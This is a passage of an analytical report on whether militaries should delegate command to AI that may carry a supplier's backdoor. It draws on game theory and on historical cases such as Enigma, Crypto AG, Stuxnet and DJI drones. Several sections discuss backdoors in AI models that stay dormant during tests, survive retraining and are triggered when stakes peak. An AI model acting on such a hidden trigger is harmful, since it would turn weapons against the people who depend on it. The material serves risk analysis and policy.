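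Buying from three suppliers would spread the risk. If each supplier's model has an independent 5% chance of compromise, the chance that all three are compromised is one in 8,000. The chance that at least one is compromised rises to 14%, but in most of those cases the army would lose only a third of its drones.

It is doubtful how independent the three models would be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a few models underpin applications in many sectors, and that even models from separate developers may share vulnerabilities because they seem to process information in similar ways. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, who had five coding agents write 48 versions of the same program, using 23 models and three programming languages. The versions still showed substantial common-mode failure. That is evidence about ordinary mistakes,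 however, and a backdoor planted by one supplier's employee would not appear in a rival supplier's model unless both had started from the same base model or the same poisoned data.

Shared flaws also weaken systems in which several AI agents check one another. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that agents built on the same model can all fail on the same input, so that their agreement is mistaken for confirmation. For example, three copies of a compromised targeting model could all approve the same wrong target.

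An army may end up using a single model without anyone deciding that it should. Each unit has good reason to pick the most accurate model available, so if one model is best, they all pick it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that this can make a group's decisions worse overall, even when the shared algorithm is more accurate for each member alone and nothing unexpected happens. They were writing about hiring and lending, but brigades that choose their own software face similar incentives.

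### An attacker who can wait

An attacker with a backdoor can save it for the right moment. Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, noticed that double agents, cracked codes and new weapons all pose the same problem. Using one risks revealing it, so the owner has to decide whether the current stakes are high enough to justify that risk.

*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) gives a formula for when an attacker should use a cyber weapon, including one that relies on an insider. The answer depends on the weapon's "stealth" (the chance that it still works next year if used now), its "persistence" (the chance that it still works next year if not used now), and how much the stakes vary. In the paper's simplest example, the stakes each year are equally likely to be anything from one to six, and using the weapon halves its chance of surviving. If the weapon has only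 a 10% chance of lasting another year unused, the attacker should use it whatever the stakes. If it is certain to last, the attacker should wait until the stakes are four or higher.

Stakes in international affairs are very uneven, because a war matters vastly more than an ordinary year. Axelrod and Iliev represent this with stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Under their formula, if a backdoor lasts indefinitely but the victim is sure to find it after one use, the attacker should wait to use it until the stakes reach 32.

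L should therefore be the loss from a failure on the worst day. If a random fault in theatre software would cause a loss of 100 on a typical day, the threshold for random faults would be 9%. For a backdoor saved for a day when failure would cause a loss of 1,000, the threshold is 1%. Planners who use past malfunctions to estimate the harm from tampering will accept far too much risk.

An attacker can wait only as long as the backdoor is likely to survive. Axelrod and Iliev suggest that this is one reason the makers of Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, used it early. The worm relied on four previously unknown software flaws, and someone might have found and fixed any of them. An army that often replaces its models with separately trained ones puts an attacker under similar pressure to act early, so the attack may come at a less important time. Retraining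 the same model helps less, because some backdoors survive retraining.

### Human command can be penetrated too

So far the calculation has treated human command as perfectly secure, which it never is. An enemy can recruit officers, forge orders or read a headquarters' messages. If h is the chance that an enemy has penetrated human command, and the loss would be the same L, delegation pays when

p < (g + hL) / (g + L).

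With h at 1%, the threshold for theatre command doubles to about 2%, and the system with a 1.2% chance of compromise becomes worth using. When L is very large, the comparison depends almost entirely on whether the machine is more likely to be compromised than the people it replaces. The possibility that AI could be compromised therefore does not by itself justify restraint.

The losses may differ, though, because a bribed officer usually controls one headquarters, while a compromised model may be running in all of them. If the loss from penetrated human command is only 100, the threshold is about 1.1%, and 1.2% is again too risky. If officers still choose the AI system's objectives and maintain its software, the risk from disloyal officers also adds to the risk from a compromised model.

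Rulers who distrust their own soldiers will put h higher. Horowitz expects this distrust to push some autocracies towards AI, after initial reluctance to give up control, because machines leave fewer people between the ruler and the use of force. Such a ruler may fear a mutiny in the air force more than a foreign backdoor in the AI.

### When a rival might delegate

Delegation becomes more attractive if a rival has already done it. Suppose that a state whose theatre commanders wait for human decisions suffers a cost c of 40 against a rival whose commanders do not. Holding back is now worth −40 instead of zero, so delegating pays when

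p < (g + c) / (g + L) = 50 / 1,010,

or about 5%. A 1.2% chance of compromise is too high if the rival holds back and acceptable if the rival delegates. The following table shows what each choice is worth to one state, on average, when p is 1.2%. The rival faces the same choices.

| | Rival holds back | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 0 | −40 |
| State delegates | −1.7 | −1.7 |

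There are two stable outcomes, one where both sides hold back and one where both delegate. In each, neither side can do better by changing its decision alone. Both sides would prefer the first, since delegating leaves each of them 1.7 worse off on average. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can each catch a hare alone but must all cooperate to catch a stag.

Restraint is the more fragile outcome, because with these numbers a state should delegate if it sees more than about a 4% chance that its rival will. *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, by the political scientist Robert Jervis, argues that cooperation is more likely when being exploited does little harm, and the same is true here. If a state that stayed slow lost 5 instead of 40 when its rival delegated, it could tolerate a one-in-three chance of that happening.

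Each side also has to consider what the other expects. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether this could make small initial fears multiply between two rational players. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, showed that it can. In their model, nearly every government would rather not arm if its rival did not, but a very small chance of facing a rival that always arms can be enough to make both sides arm with certainty. This requires each side to be unsure enough about how strongly the other is inclined to arm.

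The same thing can happen with doubts about AI. Whatever its rival does, a government will delegate if it puts p below 1% and hold back if it puts p above 5%. Suppose each government knows its own p, but knows only that its rival's is between zero and 4%, with every value equally likely. About a quarter of possible rivals then have a p below 1% and are certain to delegate. That makes holding back too risky for any government with a p below 2%, which brings the share that delegates to about half. That raises the threshold to nearly 3%, and so on until every government delegates.

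If p could instead be anywhere from zero to 10%, the process would stop with about one government in six delegating, because half of them distrust their systems too much to delegate under any circumstances. Baliga and Sjöström (2011) describe the same effect in *The Hobbesian Trap*, where fear stops spreading if enough governments are firmly peaceful. A government's restraint thus depends on both its own distrust of AI and how much it thinks its rival distrusts AI.

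Baliga and Sjöström found that even unenforceable messages between governments can reduce the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero, provided that governments determined to arm are rare. They are not rare if they make up a quarter of possible rivals. Messages can also be insincere, as when Hitler signed a 1935 naval agreement with Britain that he did not intend to keep.

Restraint is even harder to sustain if the gain is only an edge over the rival, which disappears once both sides delegate. If two governments each put p at 0.5%, each does better by delegating, whatever the other does. Yet when both delegate, each loses 5 on average, and both would have been better off holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promises alone cannot solve it because each side would gain by breaking them. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for language models, presents autonomous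 weapons as a prisoner's dilemma.

Real rivals are also unequal. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models a race in which one state is behind. In this model, the weaker state takes risks with unsafe technology to try to get ahead if the two are highly hostile and it is fairly close behind. Otherwise, it waits until it has caught up. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* that better information about a rival can raise or lower the danger, since states may learn that they are closer than they thought or further apart.

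### Leaders who misjudge the risk or escape the loss

A government acts on its own estimate of p, which may be badly wrong. Horowitz says people often trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and only later about the right amount. In the first period, leaders may delegate when, by the formula, they shouldn't. In the second, they may refuse a system that is safe enough. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025) also reports surveys in which national security officials were overconfident, which gives some reason to expect overconfidence here.

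Overconfidence does more harm than excessive caution. If leaders estimate p at 0.5% for a theatre system when it is really 3%, they expect to gain about 5 by delegating but lose 20 on average. If they estimate it at 3% when it is really 0.5%, they don't delegate and miss a gain of 5. The first mistake would also be hard to notice, because 97 times in 100 the system would be uncompromised and the decision would look like a success.

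The people who decide may not bear the loss, either. An official might get full credit for a faster army but expect little blame for a backdoor that may not be used until after they retire. If that official counts all of g but only a tenth of L, the threshold for theatre command rises from 1% to 9%. Even an uninspected system with a 5% chance of compromise then looks acceptable to them.

Domestic politics can have a similar effect. *The Hobbesian Trap* includes leaders who lose office only if they hold back while a rival acts aggressively. Baliga and Sjöström call countries with such leaders limited democracies, and conclude that they behave more aggressively than either dictatorships or full democracies. If the rival delegates to AI and such a leader has not, the country loses 40 and the leader loses office. A leader who values keeping office at another 100 has enough reason to delegate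 first even if there is only a 1.5% chance that the rival will delegate.

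## Which weapons and command systems did states keep using despite suspected tampering?

Several governments have kept using systems they had good reason to suspect were compromised, although in principle a government should stop once the risk of compromise outweighs the gain. None of the cases below involved AI, and in some the enemy could only read messages, not turn weapons against their owner. But in each, officials had to judge how seriously to take a suspicion about a system they relied on.

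### Enigma

The German armed forces used Enigma, a cipher machine with rotors and a plugboard, for much of their radio traffic in the Second World War. Meyer's *Der Fall WICHER*, a formerly top-secret article for the US National Security Agency (NSA), describes evidence the Germans collected that it might have been broken. In late 1939, soon after conquering Poland, German codebreakers found decoded German messages among captured Polish papers. Polish prisoners also told interrogators that their country had broken Enigma. Between 3 and 11 August 1943, Allied forces turned up at every U-boat meeting point at sea. The same month, a German agent in the US Navy Department, whom German military intelligence considered its best in Washington, reported that the Allies were reading orders to U-boats.

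No single office had all this evidence. The army officer who held the Polish documents was on bad terms with his counterpart at the armed forces high command and never showed them to him. The navy apparently never learned of the Polish success. The high command did not hear about the report from Washington, because Hitler had ordered in 1940 that secrets go only to people who needed them.

The Germans kept Enigma but changed how they used it. In 1940 they dropped a procedure for starting messages that their investigators had correctly identified as a weakness, and they raised the number of plugboard connections from six pairs to ten. Later they added a fourth rotor to the U-boats' machines, divided traffic among many more keys, and sent their most sensitive orders by courier, cable or enciphered teleprinter. The Allies were also reading the teleprinter traffic, but Meyer writes that the Germans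 never lost confidence in it.

Germany kept using Enigma partly because nobody could tell the Germans how an enemy would break it. The prisoners who talked had been too senior to know the method, and the young mathematicians who knew it had escaped or were never questioned. German analysts calculated that an attack would require either a special machine or a long punch-card operation, and they doubted that the Poles had attempted either. A prisoner in North Africa later described a very large British and American punch-card centre, but nobody followed up.

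The Germans also always had another explanation. They expected to lose some machines and key lists to the enemy, and such a loss would matter only until the next keys came into use. The navy blamed radar and treason for its losses. In April 1943 Admiral Dönitz, who commanded the navy, was uneasy because the Allies had located U-boats in an area where none had used its radio for days. Soon afterwards he replaced his head of communications with Ludwig Stummel, who, according to Weapons and Warfare, maintained that "repeated and thorough investigations" had shown Enigma to be unbreakable.

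The inquiry that finally found Enigma insecure was an attempt to break it. In 1944 the German navy told a lieutenant, Frowein, to study the machine's security, and within a few months he showed that 50 letters of correctly guessed text were enough to recover a key. The navy then ordered new rotors, but too late to make a difference. A rotor that would have made Enigma much harder to break had been ready for production since February 1943, but officials had put off a decision on it because they still considered the machine secure.

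It is unclear how much German leaders trusted Enigma by then. Senior cryptographers insisted after the war that it could not be broken, but they had reputations to protect, and Meyer found that captured wartime papers showed much less confidence. He argues that from 1943 the Germans acted as if they knew about a large Allied codebreaking effort. If he is right, they kept using the machine even though their suspicion was strong enough to make them change almost everything else.

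### Crypto AG

The Swiss company Crypto AG sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. From 1970 the CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, secretly owned the company and rigged its machines so they could read customers' messages. Their ownership remained secret until 2020, but there were public grounds for suspicion long before then. The Washington Post investigation that exposed the operation, reprinted in the Daily Herald, mentions careless remarks by President Ronald Reagan and documents released in the 1970s that contained incriminating letters between the company's founder and an NSA pioneer. In 1986 Reagan said he had direct and irrefutable proof that Libya was behind the bombing of a Berlin discotheque. Der Spiegel (1996) noted that the United States had apparently been reading coded messages between Tripoli and the Libyan embassy in East Berlin.

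In March 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, one of the company's best salesmen. Crypto Museum's *Hans Bühler* reports that Iran freed him in January 1993 on bail of $1 million. He then accused the company of selling rigged machines, in interviews, on television and to the Swiss police. The company denied it. Crypto Museum also reports that the Baltimore Sun published a series of articles about the company in December 1995.

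Few people could have confirmed the suspicion. Bühler did not know the machines were rigged, so his interrogators could learn nothing definite from him. Customers could open a machine and examine it, but the weaknesses were hard to find by design. According to the CIA's internal history, which the Washington Post obtained, the designers tried to hide them from the usual statistical tests and to make them look like mistakes if anyone found them.

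Several governments suspended or cancelled their contracts with Crypto AG after the arrest. Iran had been suspicious enough to jail the salesman, but it resumed buying almost immediately, according to the CIA history. In 1996, Der Spiegel still listed Iran, Iraq and Libya among the customers. The BND sold its share of the company in the early 1990s because it thought the risk of exposure had become too great. The CIA bought that share and continued the operation until 2018. In January 2008, the company still claimed relations with customers in 130 countries, according to a prospectus quoted in *NSA Backdoors in Crypto AG Ciphering Machines* (Schneier, 2008).

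Iran has never explained its decision, but an earlier case suggests how a customer could persuade itself to keep a supplier it suspects. After losing the Falklands war in 1982, Argentina suspected that its Crypto machines were compromised. The company sent a mathematician, who was secretly working with American intelligence, to Buenos Aires. He conceded that the Americans had probably broken an old voice scrambler but assured the Argentines that their main cipher machines were safe, and they kept buying. The admission made him more believable, and Argentina could check the assurance only by asking the supplier or finding cryptographers as good as the NSA's.

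Most customers also lacked a good alternative. A foreign ministry without cipher machines cannot communicate safely with its embassies, and another foreign supplier might also have had ties to an intelligence service. The Soviet Union and China, which could build their own machines, never bought from Crypto AG because they suspected its links to the West, according to DV Hardware.

### American weapons

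The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) that American weapons would often have been easy to alter. It did not report that an enemy had altered any. Between 2012 and 2017, Pentagon testers found weaknesses that could compromise the mission in nearly every major weapon system that went through operational testing. One two-person team needed an hour to get into a system and a day to take full control. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A third made a message appear on operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue.

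Operators often failed to notice test teams' attacks. One team worked undetected for several weeks. Another briefly disabled a system by rebooting it, and its operators did not suspect an attack because the system often crashed for no apparent reason.

Programme officials had seen many of these results. In one case they had fixed only one of the 20 weaknesses from an earlier test, and blamed the contractor. GAO and others had been warning about such risks since the early 1990s. Yet many programme officials told GAO that their systems were secure, including some whose systems nobody had tested. Others dismissed the results as unrealistic because the testers had received more information than an enemy would have. The testers and the NSA replied that a real enemy could spend months or years on an attack, while most tests lasted from a few days to a few weeks.

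GAO made no recommendations. The Pentagon said publicly that it was "continuously strengthening" its "defensive posture", as reported in ExecutiveGov's *Maj. Audricia Harris*. Officials expected that learning what works would take time and "possibly some missteps", according to a passage of the GAO report that Lygaas quoted in the news site CyberScoop. The Pentagon had issued at least 15 new policies and guides since 2014, and Congress had ordered it to assess every weapon system by the end of 2019. The Pentagon still planned to spend $1.66 trillion on the weapons it was developing.

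One reason was that until 2015 the Pentagon's main requirements policy did not call for new weapons to withstand cyber attack, and adding protection late in a weapon's development is harder and costs more than designing it in from the start. Repairs are also slow. One programme was supposed to install software fixes within 21 days, but fully testing a fix could take months, because a fault that is only annoying in an email system could bring down an aircraft.

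Later reports give little sign that fear has grown. *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, from the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E), warned in its report for fiscal year 2023 that an advanced enemy would probably degrade critical missions until defences improved. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that fewer major programmes had completed key cybersecurity assessments on time than the year before. Among programmes on a faster track for prototyping and early fielding, only four of 19 had done so or planned to, compared with three of 12 a year earlier.

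Two of the late programmes are for the B-52, a bomber that can carry nuclear weapons. The Air Force plans to start producing its new engines and its new radar before running two important cybersecurity tests on each. Both programme offices told GAO that they urgently needed to replace ageing equipment. The figures show that the Pentagon is willing to commit to a weapon before it knows how secure the weapon is. They measure only when programmes test, so they do not show that the weapons have become easier to attack.

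### Stuxnet

In the American case, nobody had shown that an enemy exploited the weaknesses, but attackers did exploit weaknesses at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. The Stuxnet worm changed the speed of the centrifuges while replaying recordings of normal readings to the control room, so engineers could see that machines were breaking but not why. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) attributes the operation to the United States, and most accounts add Israel.

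Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly counted the centrifuges. In round numbers, they found:

| Date | Enriching uranium | Installed in total |
|---|---|---|
| May 2009 | 4,900 | 7,200 |
| November 2009 | 3,900 | 8,700 |
| January 2010 | 3,800 | 8,600 |
| November 2010 | 4,800 | 8,400 |
| February 2011 | 5,200 | 8,000 |

The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, and thought the Stuxnet worm was probably the cause. The number of centrifuges operating fell by more than a fifth. But they were a crude design that often broke anyway, so nobody can say how much of the drop Stuxnet caused. Iran kept installing centrifuges during the attack, and within about a year more of them were enriching uranium than before. By late 2013 Iran had installed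 more than 15,000 of the same basic type at Natanz.

Iran's engineers did not know about the worm while it was doing most of its damage. A Belarusian security company discovered it in June 2010, and foreign researchers worked out its target that autumn. In November President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges. Inspectors who visited one day that month found no centrifuges enriching uranium. Iran did not explain the stoppage, and most of the centrifuges were running again within a week.

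The best evidence of lost confidence comes from the attackers. American officials told David Sanger of the New York Times that the operation was meant to make Iran's engineers doubt their own competence. According to his 2012 account, when a few centrifuges failed, the Iranians shut down whole groups of 164 to look for sabotage, and they dismissed some staff. They distrusted their instruments so much that they posted people in the plant to radio back what they saw. The officials had an interest in describing the operation as a success, and no Iranian account confirms the details. If they were right, distrust somewhat reduced Iran's production and led it to add human monitoring, but did not make it give up the centrifuges.

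Iran had several reasons to keep using its centrifuges after the Stuxnet attack. Sanctions prevented it from openly buying better ones, it could build these itself, and its leaders had staked their prestige on enrichment. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* also cites the political scientist Jon Lindsay's observation that Stuxnet's physical effects were short-lived. Once researchers had published how the worm worked, Iran could search for it and remove it, which left much less doubt, but a backdoor in an AI model would be harder to remove.

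### North Korea's missile tests

In March 2017 Sanger and his colleague William Broad reported that President Barack Obama had ordered the Pentagon three years earlier to step up cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile programme, in the hope of making test launches fail within seconds. The United States has never published evidence of what, if anything, the attacks achieved.

Suspicion centred on the Musudan, a missile with enough range to reach the American territory of Guam. North Korea tested it eight times in 2016, and seven of the tests failed. The Soviet submarine missile it was derived from had failed in only about 13% of launches. Kim Jong Un reportedly ordered an investigation that autumn into whether the United States was sabotaging launches. There is no public record of what the investigators found or whether they told the engineers.

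Sceptics thought ordinary engineering problems were enough to explain the failures. Jeffrey Lewis, an expert on North Korea's missiles, pointed out in 2017 that about three-quarters of the country's launches since 2014 had succeeded, and that the failures were concentrated in new designs. Older missiles such as the Scud flew reliably. New rockets often fail, and North Korea rushed its Musudan tests, sometimes launching again only days after a failure, before engineers could have fixed much. Sabotage could produce the same pattern if the attackers targeted new designs or imported parts. The test record therefore doesn't show whether sabotage caused the failures. The comparison with the Soviet missile also proves little, because North Korea had changed the design and had much less experience with its engine.

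North Korea stopped testing the Musudan after October 2016 and turned to missiles with a different engine. The first, the Hwasong-12, failed three times in April 2017 before it flew in May. In July North Korea launched its first intercontinental missile, and in November it launched one that could probably reach anywhere in the United States. In 2023 it flew a solid-fuel intercontinental missile, which takes less time to prepare for launch.

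If the United States was sabotaging North Korea's missile programme, it delayed one missile and did not stop the others. Kim may have dropped the Musudan because he feared sabotage or because it did not work. Either way, he kept testing missiles, and each success was some evidence that the enemy could not stop them. Successful tests of an AI system would be less reassuring, because it might contain a backdoor that stays inactive during tests.

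### Why suspicion did not lead to withdrawal

A state that keeps a suspect system may be sensibly worried about how hard it would be to replace, rather than committing the sunk-cost fallacy of keeping it because of money already spent. Germany would have had to build tens of thousands of new cipher machines and distribute them in the middle of a war. The B-52 offices were worried about old engines and radars wearing out, not about wasting past spending. In the earlier calculation, a system with no good substitute has a very large g, so its owner can rationally tolerate a high chance of compromise. A state that has dismissed the analysts and operators whom an AI system replaced would be in a similar position.

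Sabotage is also harder to detect in equipment that often fails on its own. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance that an enemy is sabotaging its centrifuges, and that sabotage would certainly cause a bad month. If a third of all months are bad anyway, one bad month should raise its estimate only to about 14%. If only one month in 50 is normally bad, the estimate should rise to about 72%. The owners of Iran's fragile centrifuges and of the American system that kept crashing therefore had good reason to suspect a fault first. An attacker who wants to stay hidden can choose equipment that already breaks often, or cause failures that resemble the usual ones.

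Some of the officials who heard the warnings had reasons to discount them. Stummel had spent years defending Enigma, while Frowein had no such stake in it. An American programme manager who took a test result seriously might have had to delay the programme. In Germany, secrecy rules also kept each service from learning what the others suspected. Each office had only one of the Polish papers, the agent's report and the record of U-boat meetings, and someone who had seen all three might have reached a different conclusion.

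These cases weaken the fourth premise of the restraint argument, that leaders who fear a compromise will hold back. States that suspected tampering often kept the system and added safeguards, such as more plugboard connections on Enigma and human observers at Natanz. Such measures can reduce the harm, but they can also make officials feel they have dealt with the problem when the enemy still has the access that mattered.

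How far this applies to AI depends partly on what an enemy could do with a compromised system. Someone who breaks a cipher learns what an army intends, which can be disastrous, but the army still controls its weapons. Iran's willingness to buy suspect cipher machines therefore does not show that it would accept suspect software in a missile. The American weapons are a closer parallel, because attackers who got in could have changed how the weapons behaved, and the Pentagon kept buying them. But although the Pentagon knew the weapons had weaknesses, it did not know of any enemy that had already exploited them.

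### Cases that nobody can see

The evidence also comes from an unrepresentative set of cases. Sabotage that nobody detects leaves no record, and governments usually keep what they do detect secret. The public did not learn until the 1970s that the Allies had broken Enigma, and the CIA's purchase of Crypto AG stayed secret for half a century. Gartzke and Lindsay describe Canopy Wing, an American Cold War plan that included using computer-simulated voices to give false orders to Soviet aircraft and submarines. The plan is known because an East German intelligence officer obtained documents about it.

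Gartzke and Lindsay argue that a state that has penetrated an enemy's nuclear command system cannot reveal this without losing the advantage, so the enemy may keep relying on a deterrent that no longer works. The enemy would then be using a compromised system without suspecting it, so the case would not show how fear of compromise affects a state's decisions.

The known cases also leave out programmes that officials quietly dropped, which would be evidence that states do abandon systems they suspect. A ministry that rejects a supplier because of a rumour may cite price or delay, or give no reason. GAO withheld the names of the weapons whose tests it reviewed, so outsiders could not tell whether the Pentagon later cancelled one because of the results. The Musudan might have been dropped over suspected tampering. A system that stays in service for decades has much more time to cause a scandal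 than one abandoned at the first doubt, so the known cases probably make states look more tolerant of suspected tampering than they are.

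## When did fear of tampering change what a military bought or used?

Some armed forces have openly stopped buying or using equipment because they distrusted it, though programmes that officials drop quietly leave little trace. They usually replaced the equipment with something that did the same job, and some went back to the suspect product when they needed it badly enough.

### Old hardware in US nuclear command

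Until June 2019 the US Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in one of the systems that would carry a launch order to nuclear forces. GAO's *Federal Agencies Need to Address Aging Legacy Systems* (2016) dates the system to 1963 and describes it as running on an IBM computer from the 1970s. Insinna, in *The US nuclear forces' Dr. Strangelove-era messaging system*, quotes Lieutenant Colonel Jason Rossi, the officer in charge of maintaining it: "You can't hack something that doesn't have an IP address." FedTech (2016) reported that the Pentagon had defended the floppy disks on similar grounds. But a Pentagon spokeswoman told NPR, in a story carried by WRVO (2016), that the system remained in use "because, in short, it still works".

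The Pentagon's plans fit her explanation better than Rossi's. By March 2016 it was starting a $60 million replacement of the whole system, due in fiscal year 2020, and it planned to swap the floppy disks for memory cards by late 2017. Officials who thought the system's age protected it would hardly have made these plans. Both projects seem to have run late. The new storage arrived in 2019, and that autumn the Air Force was still looking for a replacement for the rest.

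The old machines were also hard to maintain. GAO found that spare parts were hard to get, and Insinna describes technicians spending hours at a microscope to repair a single circuit board. The Air Force hired civilians for this work because airmen would have needed years of training. It accepted these difficulties for a system with 175 users and a budget of $5.6 million a year, which suggests that replacing it was never urgent enough to compete with other projects.

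Security better explains why the system was isolated than why it was old, since a new computer can also be kept off the internet. Isolation doesn't keep out insiders, and someone on the Air Force team that constantly rewrote the system's software could have tampered with it. Malware can also get into isolated systems, as Stuxnet had already done at a plant in Iran. The old technology's one clear advantage is that a small program on a simple computer is much easier to check completely than a neural network. Fear of tampering may have delayed modernisation a little here, but cost and inertia probably did more.

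### Chinese drones in the US Army and in Ukraine

The US Army's decision to stop using drones from the Chinese company DJI is a clearer case. They were the Army's most widely used commercial drones, and it had issued more than 300 separate airworthiness approvals for them. On 2 August 2017, the Army ordered every unit to stop flying them, uninstall DJI's software and remove the batteries. The order, reproduced in sUAS News' *US Army calls for units to discontinue use of DJI equipment* (2017), gave "increased awareness of cyber vulnerabilities" as the reason. It also covered any other drone that contained DJI parts.

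The Army acted on incomplete evidence. Its order cited a classified report by its own research laboratory and a Navy memo, which the National Security Archive (2019) later obtained. According to the memo, public research suggested that outsiders could intercept the drones' radio link and that the drones could send images to remote servers without the operator knowing, but nobody had completed a thorough study. *Official Navy memo on DJI drones noted cheap cost risk* (Atherton, 2019) points out that the Navy suggested precautions, such as covering the camera when it was not in use and keeping the controller off military networks, rather than a ban. The Army chose a much stronger response, though the classified report may have given it better evidence.

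In May 2018 the Pentagon widened the ban to all off-the-shelf commercial drones, whoever made them, but within months it was granting exemptions. The Air Force and Navy used them to buy DJI drones for some of their most secretive units, including the SEALs. A spokesman said the exemptions met "urgent needs". A month after the broadcaster VOA revealed the purchases, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, Ellen Lord, said the drones were only targets for testing defences (VOA, *US Military Bought Chinese-Made Drones for Target Practice*).

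Congress then banned Chinese drones by law, with an exception for that kind of testing. In 2021 a leaked Pentagon report cleared two DJI models made for government use. Inside Defense's *DOD reiterates opposition to DJI's drones* recounts that the Pentagon disowned the report as "inaccurate and uncoordinated". By then, a favourable inspection was not going to get DJI drones back into military use. NDSU, a public university in North Dakota, planned to stop using such drones because another law banned spending federal money on them from December 2025.

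Even so, the Air Force was buying DJI drones again in August 2026 so that guards at a nuclear missile base could practise against them. TechRadar's *USAF is buying banned DJI drones to train its operators* reports that the Air Force planned to replace the drones' built-in software so that they could not communicate with foreign parties or military networks.

Ukraine had more direct reason to suspect its DJI drones but kept flying them. In March 2022 Mykhailo Fedorov, then a deputy prime minister, said that Russian forces were finding Ukrainian drone pilots with AeroScope, a DJI receiver that shows where a drone and its operator are. DJI called the allegation "complete nonsense", according to Gordon (2022), in *Chinese drone maker DJI has suspended sales in both Ukraine and Russia*. But in a letter published by DroneXL (2022), the company confirmed that all its recent drones broadcast this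 information and that users could not turn the broadcast off. It offered to ground every DJI drone in Ukraine by blocking flights there, which is unlikely to have reassured anyone worried about who controlled the drones.

The next year Ukraine's prime minister said that the country was buying up to 60% of world production of DJI's Mavic, according to RBC-Ukraine. *Ukraine unveils new Mavic alternative, but Chinese dependence persists* (Laichter, 2026) still describes Mavics as common on both sides of the front. They are cheap and easy to fly, and soldiers use them to find enemy infantry and correct artillery fire. Without them, a unit would have lost much of its view of the battlefield.

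Ukraine is now trying to reduce its dependence on China, mainly because it fears losing the supply. Fedorov, by then defence minister, announced a Ukrainian replacement for the Mavic in January 2026, according to DroneXL (2026). In September the manufacturer Vyriy presented another, without giving a price or a production target. ABC News' *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine's drone arsenal* (2026) reports that the share of imported drone parts coming directly from China fell from nearly 90% at the start of 2024 to 28% in the first eight months of 2026. Some of the rest was probably also Chinese, shipped through Poland or the Czech Republic. One Ukrainian manufacturer estimated that switching entirely to Western parts could raise costs by up to 60% and cut production by about as much. Hood's *Ukraine's Drone War Exposes An Uncomfortable Reliance On China* reports that the European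 Union has waived procurement rules because of this dependence.

So two armies had doubts about the same drones and reached opposite decisions. The American military had not found anything as useful for the price, but in 2017 it could manage with fewer small drones, while Ukraine could not. This means g in the earlier calculation was far larger for Ukraine. The comparison can't show that g alone explains the decisions, because the two countries also differ in wealth and in their relations with China, which Washington treats as its main rival.

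### The Chinese alloy in the F-35

On 7 September 2022 the Pentagon stopped accepting new F-35s, its most advanced fighter in production, because a magnet in each contained an alloy from China. All 850 jets delivered by then contained the same alloy, according to Aviation Week's *Revelation of Chinese Magnet Supplier Triggers F-35 Delivery Crisis*.

The Pentagon halted deliveries of the F-35 over a magnet made with Chinese alloy because the law forbids it to buy certain metals from China, among other countries. The magnet was in a unit that helps start the engine and provides emergency power. Deliveries stopped even though a Pentagon spokesman, quoted in Bloomberg News' *F-35 Deliveries Halted Over Use of Chinese Alloy, Pentagon Says*, said that the magnet "does not transmit information or harm the integrity of the aircraft".

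The halt lasted a month, until the Pentagon's head of acquisition, William LaPlante, signed a national security waiver. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *With Pentagon Waiver, Deliveries Resume of New F-35s With Chinese Magnets* reports that 18 finished jets had been waiting and that the waiver covered 126. The supplier, Honeywell, had already found another source for the alloy, and nobody had to replace the magnets in the older jets. A 2014 Reuters story, carried by the Lincoln Daily News, describes earlier waivers for parts on 115 F-35s, including $2 magnets. The official responsible said those waivers prevented delays and saved millions of dollars in refitting.

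The Pentagon thus stopped deliveries over a harmless magnet but kept buying weapons whose computers its own testers had broken into. Because a law covered the magnet, officials had to stop deliveries until someone senior took responsibility for an exception. Programme managers were free to carry on after a bad test result.

In July 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that makes these exceptions harder to get. From January 2027, a contractor who wants a waiver will generally need an approved plan and timetable for removing the forbidden material (Sopcisak, Leibham and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Defense Supply Chains, Critical Materials*). The order also calls for rules that would make contractors trace every component, including software, through their supply chains. Those rules could eventually matter for AI, but they do not exist yet, and a record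 of where software came from would not reveal a backdoor planted by an approved supplier.

### American control of the F-35

Foreign buyers of the F-35 worry instead that the United States might disable their jets or let them become useless. Their concern grew in March 2025, after the Trump administration briefly stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine. A spokesman for the German defence company Hensoldt told the newspaper *Bild* that talk of a "kill switch" in the F-35 was more than a rumour. The Pentagon's F-35 office replied that there was no such switch, and nobody has produced public evidence of one.

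Foreign F-35s depend on American spare parts, software updates and data files that help the jet recognise enemy radars. Without any secret switch, Washington could withhold these, which would gradually ground a fleet or leave it much easier to shoot down. Unlike a hidden compromise, this is a threat to availability that the buyer would notice. But a buyer who fears either one has the same options, so these governments' decisions are still useful evidence.

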